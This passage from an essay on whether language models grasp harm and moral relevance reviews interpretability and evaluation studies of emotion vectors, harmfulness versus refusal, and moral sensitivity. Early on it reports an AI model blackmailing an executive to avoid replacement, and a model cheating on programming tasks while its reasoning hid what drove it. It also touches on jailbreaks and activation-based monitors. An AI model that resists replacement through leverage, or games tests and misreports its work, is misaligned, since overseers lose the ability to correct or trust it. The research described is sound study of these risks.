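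The researchers first gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64 and used its choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had equal ratings and one gained 212 points, the model would choose that one about 77 per cent of the time.

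In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant. It learned from the company's emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate and adding "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails the executive in this test.

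The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, sometimes while its reasoning read as calm and methodical. In those cases, the model's account of what it was doing left out something that affected its behavior.

These experiments show that the vectors can influence decisions, although many other mechanisms probably contribute. They do not directly show that the "afraid" vector leads the model to warn someone about an overdose, since that is a different task.

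Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion leads it to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They say this does not imply that the model feels anything. These representations respond to the emotions of the user, of Claude and of characters in a story. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no pattern that persistently represented one speaker's emotional state. A classifier they trained to look for one worked on their test dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content.

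A friend who heard about the overdose would probably still be worried after the conversation had moved on. The researchers point out that the model might achieve something similar by using attention to retrieve the earlier message when it became relevant again. Such a mechanism could be part of caring if caring only means being disposed to act protectively, but the study provides no evidence of caring in a sense that requires a stake or a feeling.

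Other teams have repeated parts of the work. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) made vectors for the same 171 emotions in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main difference among the vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The correlation with ratings of intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. The team did not repeat the dose test or the steering.

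*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested steering with emotion vectors in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and steering changed the models' behaviour at every size. The smallest models are about as large as GPT-2 Small, which can barely keep up a coherent conversation. A model can therefore have emotion vectors that affect its output without being able to explain much about why anything is dangerous.

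### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A model's refusal of a harmful request does not by itself show that it has recognised the harm. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in their internal activity. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction might have represented harm, or only the act of refusing.

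In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that at the last token of the user's request, the internal activity of the models they studied mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, it mainly reflected whether the model was going to refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activity at the last token of the request still indicated that the request was harmless.

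Steering the models supported the distinction. Pushing their activity in the harmfulness direction made them judge harmless requests to be harmful when asked about them. Pushing it in the refusal direction made them refuse but mostly left those judgements unchanged. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

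A model can therefore represent harm without acting on it, like the brain-damaged card players who could explain which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Whether a model complies or refuses doesn't show whether it detected the harm. One of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples is consistent with this. A user wanted to get more money out of young, low-income players of a game with gambling features. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms in its reasoning, and somewhat less active when it then refused.

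A harmfulness direction may still not represent who would suffer or how. Researchers find it by comparing requests that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, so it could combine many unrelated signs of trouble. Researchers have to ask a model for more than a harmful-or-harmless verdict to find out whether it can identify what makes a situation morally serious.

### Moral details among irrelevant ones

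Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six models to list the morally relevant features of a short moral case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a judgement, and say what further information would help. People without training in philosophy answered the same questions. Almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

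The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

Published cases make this task easier. Their writers leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and often end with an explicit dilemma. These cases might also have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished cases, removed the morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details.

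The researchers reported each result as β, the natural logarithm of the odds that people would prefer a model's answer to the human one. A β of 0 means a 50 per cent chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β for identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so the chance that people would prefer its answer fell from about 53 to 41 per cent.

| Model | Chance of beating the human answer on published cases | On new cases with irrelevant details |
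|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The reversal was modest and occurred in only half the models. The human standard was also fairly high, because the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The professional philosophers added for the second experiment did no better than the other people.

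The second set of cases differed from the first in several ways, so irrelevant detail may not have caused the whole decline. The second set also lacked loaded words, which could have mattered as much. A model that uses such words as a proxy for moral importance would do well on published cases and worse on cases without those words.

All six of those models are now old. In July 2026, much of the same group tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) examines whether distractions change which moral features a model names. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 cases about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty, set in personal, professional and wider social life.

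Each case appeared in its original form and with five kinds of distraction. Three were short, unrelated stories with a positive, neutral or negative mood. The fourth added irrelevant details to the case itself, including some that would matter morally in other circumstances. The fifth was an unrelated earlier conversation. Two experts checked a sample of the cases with added details and almost always agreed that the details made no moral difference.

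The researchers used a separate program to turn each feature that a model listed into a vector. They measured how closely the features it listed with a distraction matched those it listed without one, where 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, they measured the similarity between a model's answers to pairs of unrelated cases.

The average similarity between original and distracted answers was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not much of the list's content. Under several of the distractions, a much smaller model scored near or below the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failures.

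### Whether stable answers show a grasp of the reasons

The two studies don't contradict each other. In the 2025 study, people compared the models' answers with human ones, while in the 2026 study, a program compared each model's answers with that model's other answers. A model that overlooked the same important feature every time would have done badly in the first study and well in the second.

Kilov and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, because a model could give the same vague list of moral considerations every time. The comparison with unrelated cases partly addresses this worry, because if a model had given one list for every case, its answers to unrelated cases would have matched as closely as its answers to the same case.

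But a model could also produce stable, specific lists by restating the plot. Given a case about a nurse and a missing drug, it would list the nurse and the missing drug, whether or not a cheerful story came first. The choice of cases may also have helped, because the researchers favoured cases that scored high on a dictionary of moral vocabulary, whereas in 2025 they had removed such vocabulary. The newer models might therefore still have been relying partly on loaded words.

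Distractions test only whether a model ignores what doesn't matter, while Woodward's what-if question requires changing a fact that does. Suppose a carer opens the letters of an old man with poor eyesight and reads them to him. She is helping him if he asked her to, but violating his privacy if he told her to leave them alone. The two versions could share nearly every word, and a list that mentioned the carer, the letters and his poor eyesight would be much the same for both. A model that understood the case would list the violation of privacy only for the second.

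In the 2025 study, the models were asked for reasons directly. Even on the harder cases, no model differed significantly from people in how well it connected reasons to the features it had named. The models could thus explain a feature's importance about as convincingly as people could, though some were worse at finding the feature. For a machine trained on human explanations, producing a good reason and using it to decide what is relevant may be separate abilities.

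### Principles and shortcuts in one model

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers alone which mechanism produced them. For this reason, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reviewed findings about the internal workings of models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own type of evidence.

At the first level, a model connects many descriptions of one thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in indirect descriptions and in photographs. Its strongest responses occurred only when the input mentioned or showed the bridge. When the researchers raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

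At the second level, a model connects such concepts into facts and tracks changes. The Othello network does this when it updates its representation of the board after each move.

At the third level, a model uses a principle that connects many facts. The best example is a network for the addition task that Freeborn used, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing by 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out that such a network treats numbers as rotations around a circle, like hours on a 113-hour clock. To add 55 and 71, it turns 55 steps and then 71 more. The total of 126 steps is one full turn plus 13 steps, so the answer is 13. The network repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds, because a single circle gives neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 almost the same score.

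Nanda's team also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training, and found that the general, circular method had already formed while the network was still relying on memorised answers. The network's accuracy on new sums jumped only after training had removed those answers.

Large language models seem to stay in that condition. When one version of Claude was asked for 36 + 59, one mechanism estimated the total at roughly 92 and others computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Near the end of a game, when simpler rules are enough to find a legal move, the Othello network appears to rely less on its representation of the board.

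In language models, the shortcut of judging by plausibility sometimes overrides logic. Researchers found one mechanism that follows an argument's logical form regardless of its subject, and others that respond to whether its statements are plausible. As a result, a model is more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one implying that some apples are institutions.

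Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They conclude that models have some real understanding, but that success on a wide range of tasks doesn't show whether a principle or a collection of shortcuts produced it. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people also try to replace them with a few principles that explain many cases, and that models have no comparable drive.

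If they are right, asking whether a model understands overdoses or morality is too general. The model might use a principle for one question and a shortcut for the next, or both for the same question.

### What brittleness shows

Before researchers could look inside models in this way, many judged whether models understood morality from their errors and inconsistencies. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Joshua Albrecht and colleagues examined models that had outscored people on a set of ethical questions. The models made basic errors that people rarely make, and rewording a question without changing its moral content could reverse their verdicts. Critics concluded that such models rely on patterns of wording and don't understand morality.

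The argument depends on the assumption that someone who understood a case would give the same verdict however it was worded. People don't meet that standard. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one response was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent did. Few would conclude that these people had no idea why deaths matter.

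A reversed verdict shows that the wording influenced that answer when it should not have, but the model may still have a better mechanism that a shortcut overrode. To show that a model lacks understanding altogether, a critic would need to find that its successes also depend on surface patterns.

Success in mathematics is hard to explain that way. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored them.

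A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The Olympiad sets new problems each year, so neither system could have memorised the solutions. A system that could only reproduce familiar patterns of words would almost certainly have failed to produce proofs in which every step had to follow logically.

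These results also bear on a distinction Beckmann and Queloz drew in 2025 between the principles a model acquires in training and the ability to discover a new principle when given a new problem. They thought models had much more trouble with discovery. Solving new Olympiad problems seems to require at least some of that ability.

The proofs are weaker evidence that models have stopped being brittle. A proof checker rejects every faulty step, so a model can fail many times and still end with a correct proof. The proof shows that the model can do the work, but not how often it goes wrong. Someone who asks about an overdose usually gets one answer, and no program checks whether that answer is correct.

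### Trusting a model in an unfamiliar case

A shortcut and a principle can give the same answer in every familiar case. Suppose a model has two mechanisms for questions about paracetamol. One warns the user whenever the number of milligrams is large, and the other compares the dose with what the user's liver can handle.

| What the user reports | The shortcut | The principle |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mg today | Reassure | Reassure |
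| 8,000 mg at once | Warn | Warn |
| 8,000 mg over four days, in a healthy adult | Warn | Reassure |
| 3,000 mg today, in a heavy drinker with liver disease | Reassure | Warn |

Test questions like the last two would reveal which mechanism was in control, because they change a relevant fact while the number points to the opposite answer. A thousand questions like the first two would not, even with jokes or irrelevant stories added, since neither mechanism responds to them. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model for unusual patients needs to know how it does on questions that change a relevant fact, which can't be learned from a high average score.

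A better test of whether a model understands why drinking matters than asking it to explain is to give it a case with the drinking buried among other details and see whether its advice changes. An explanation is not enough, because the model might explain that alcohol makes the liver more vulnerable and still rely on a shortcut when a user mentions his drinking in passing.

Looking inside the model can also help. Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early signs of misbehaviour, such as a surge in the "desperate" vector. Like any other detector, such a monitor can fail if it relies on a signal that tracks only part of what makes a situation dangerous. If the "afraid" vector responded only to the number of milligrams, it would stay low for the heavy drinker, and the monitor would miss the danger.

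How far we should trust a model also depends on what happens when it is wrong. A mathematician loses little by trying a model on an unfamiliar problem, because the proof checker Lean will reject a bad proof. A healthy adult who gets an unnecessary warning loses the time it takes to call a poisons helpline. A heavy drinker who gets false reassurance may feel well for a day while his liver fails, and by then the treatment that would have saved him may no longer work.
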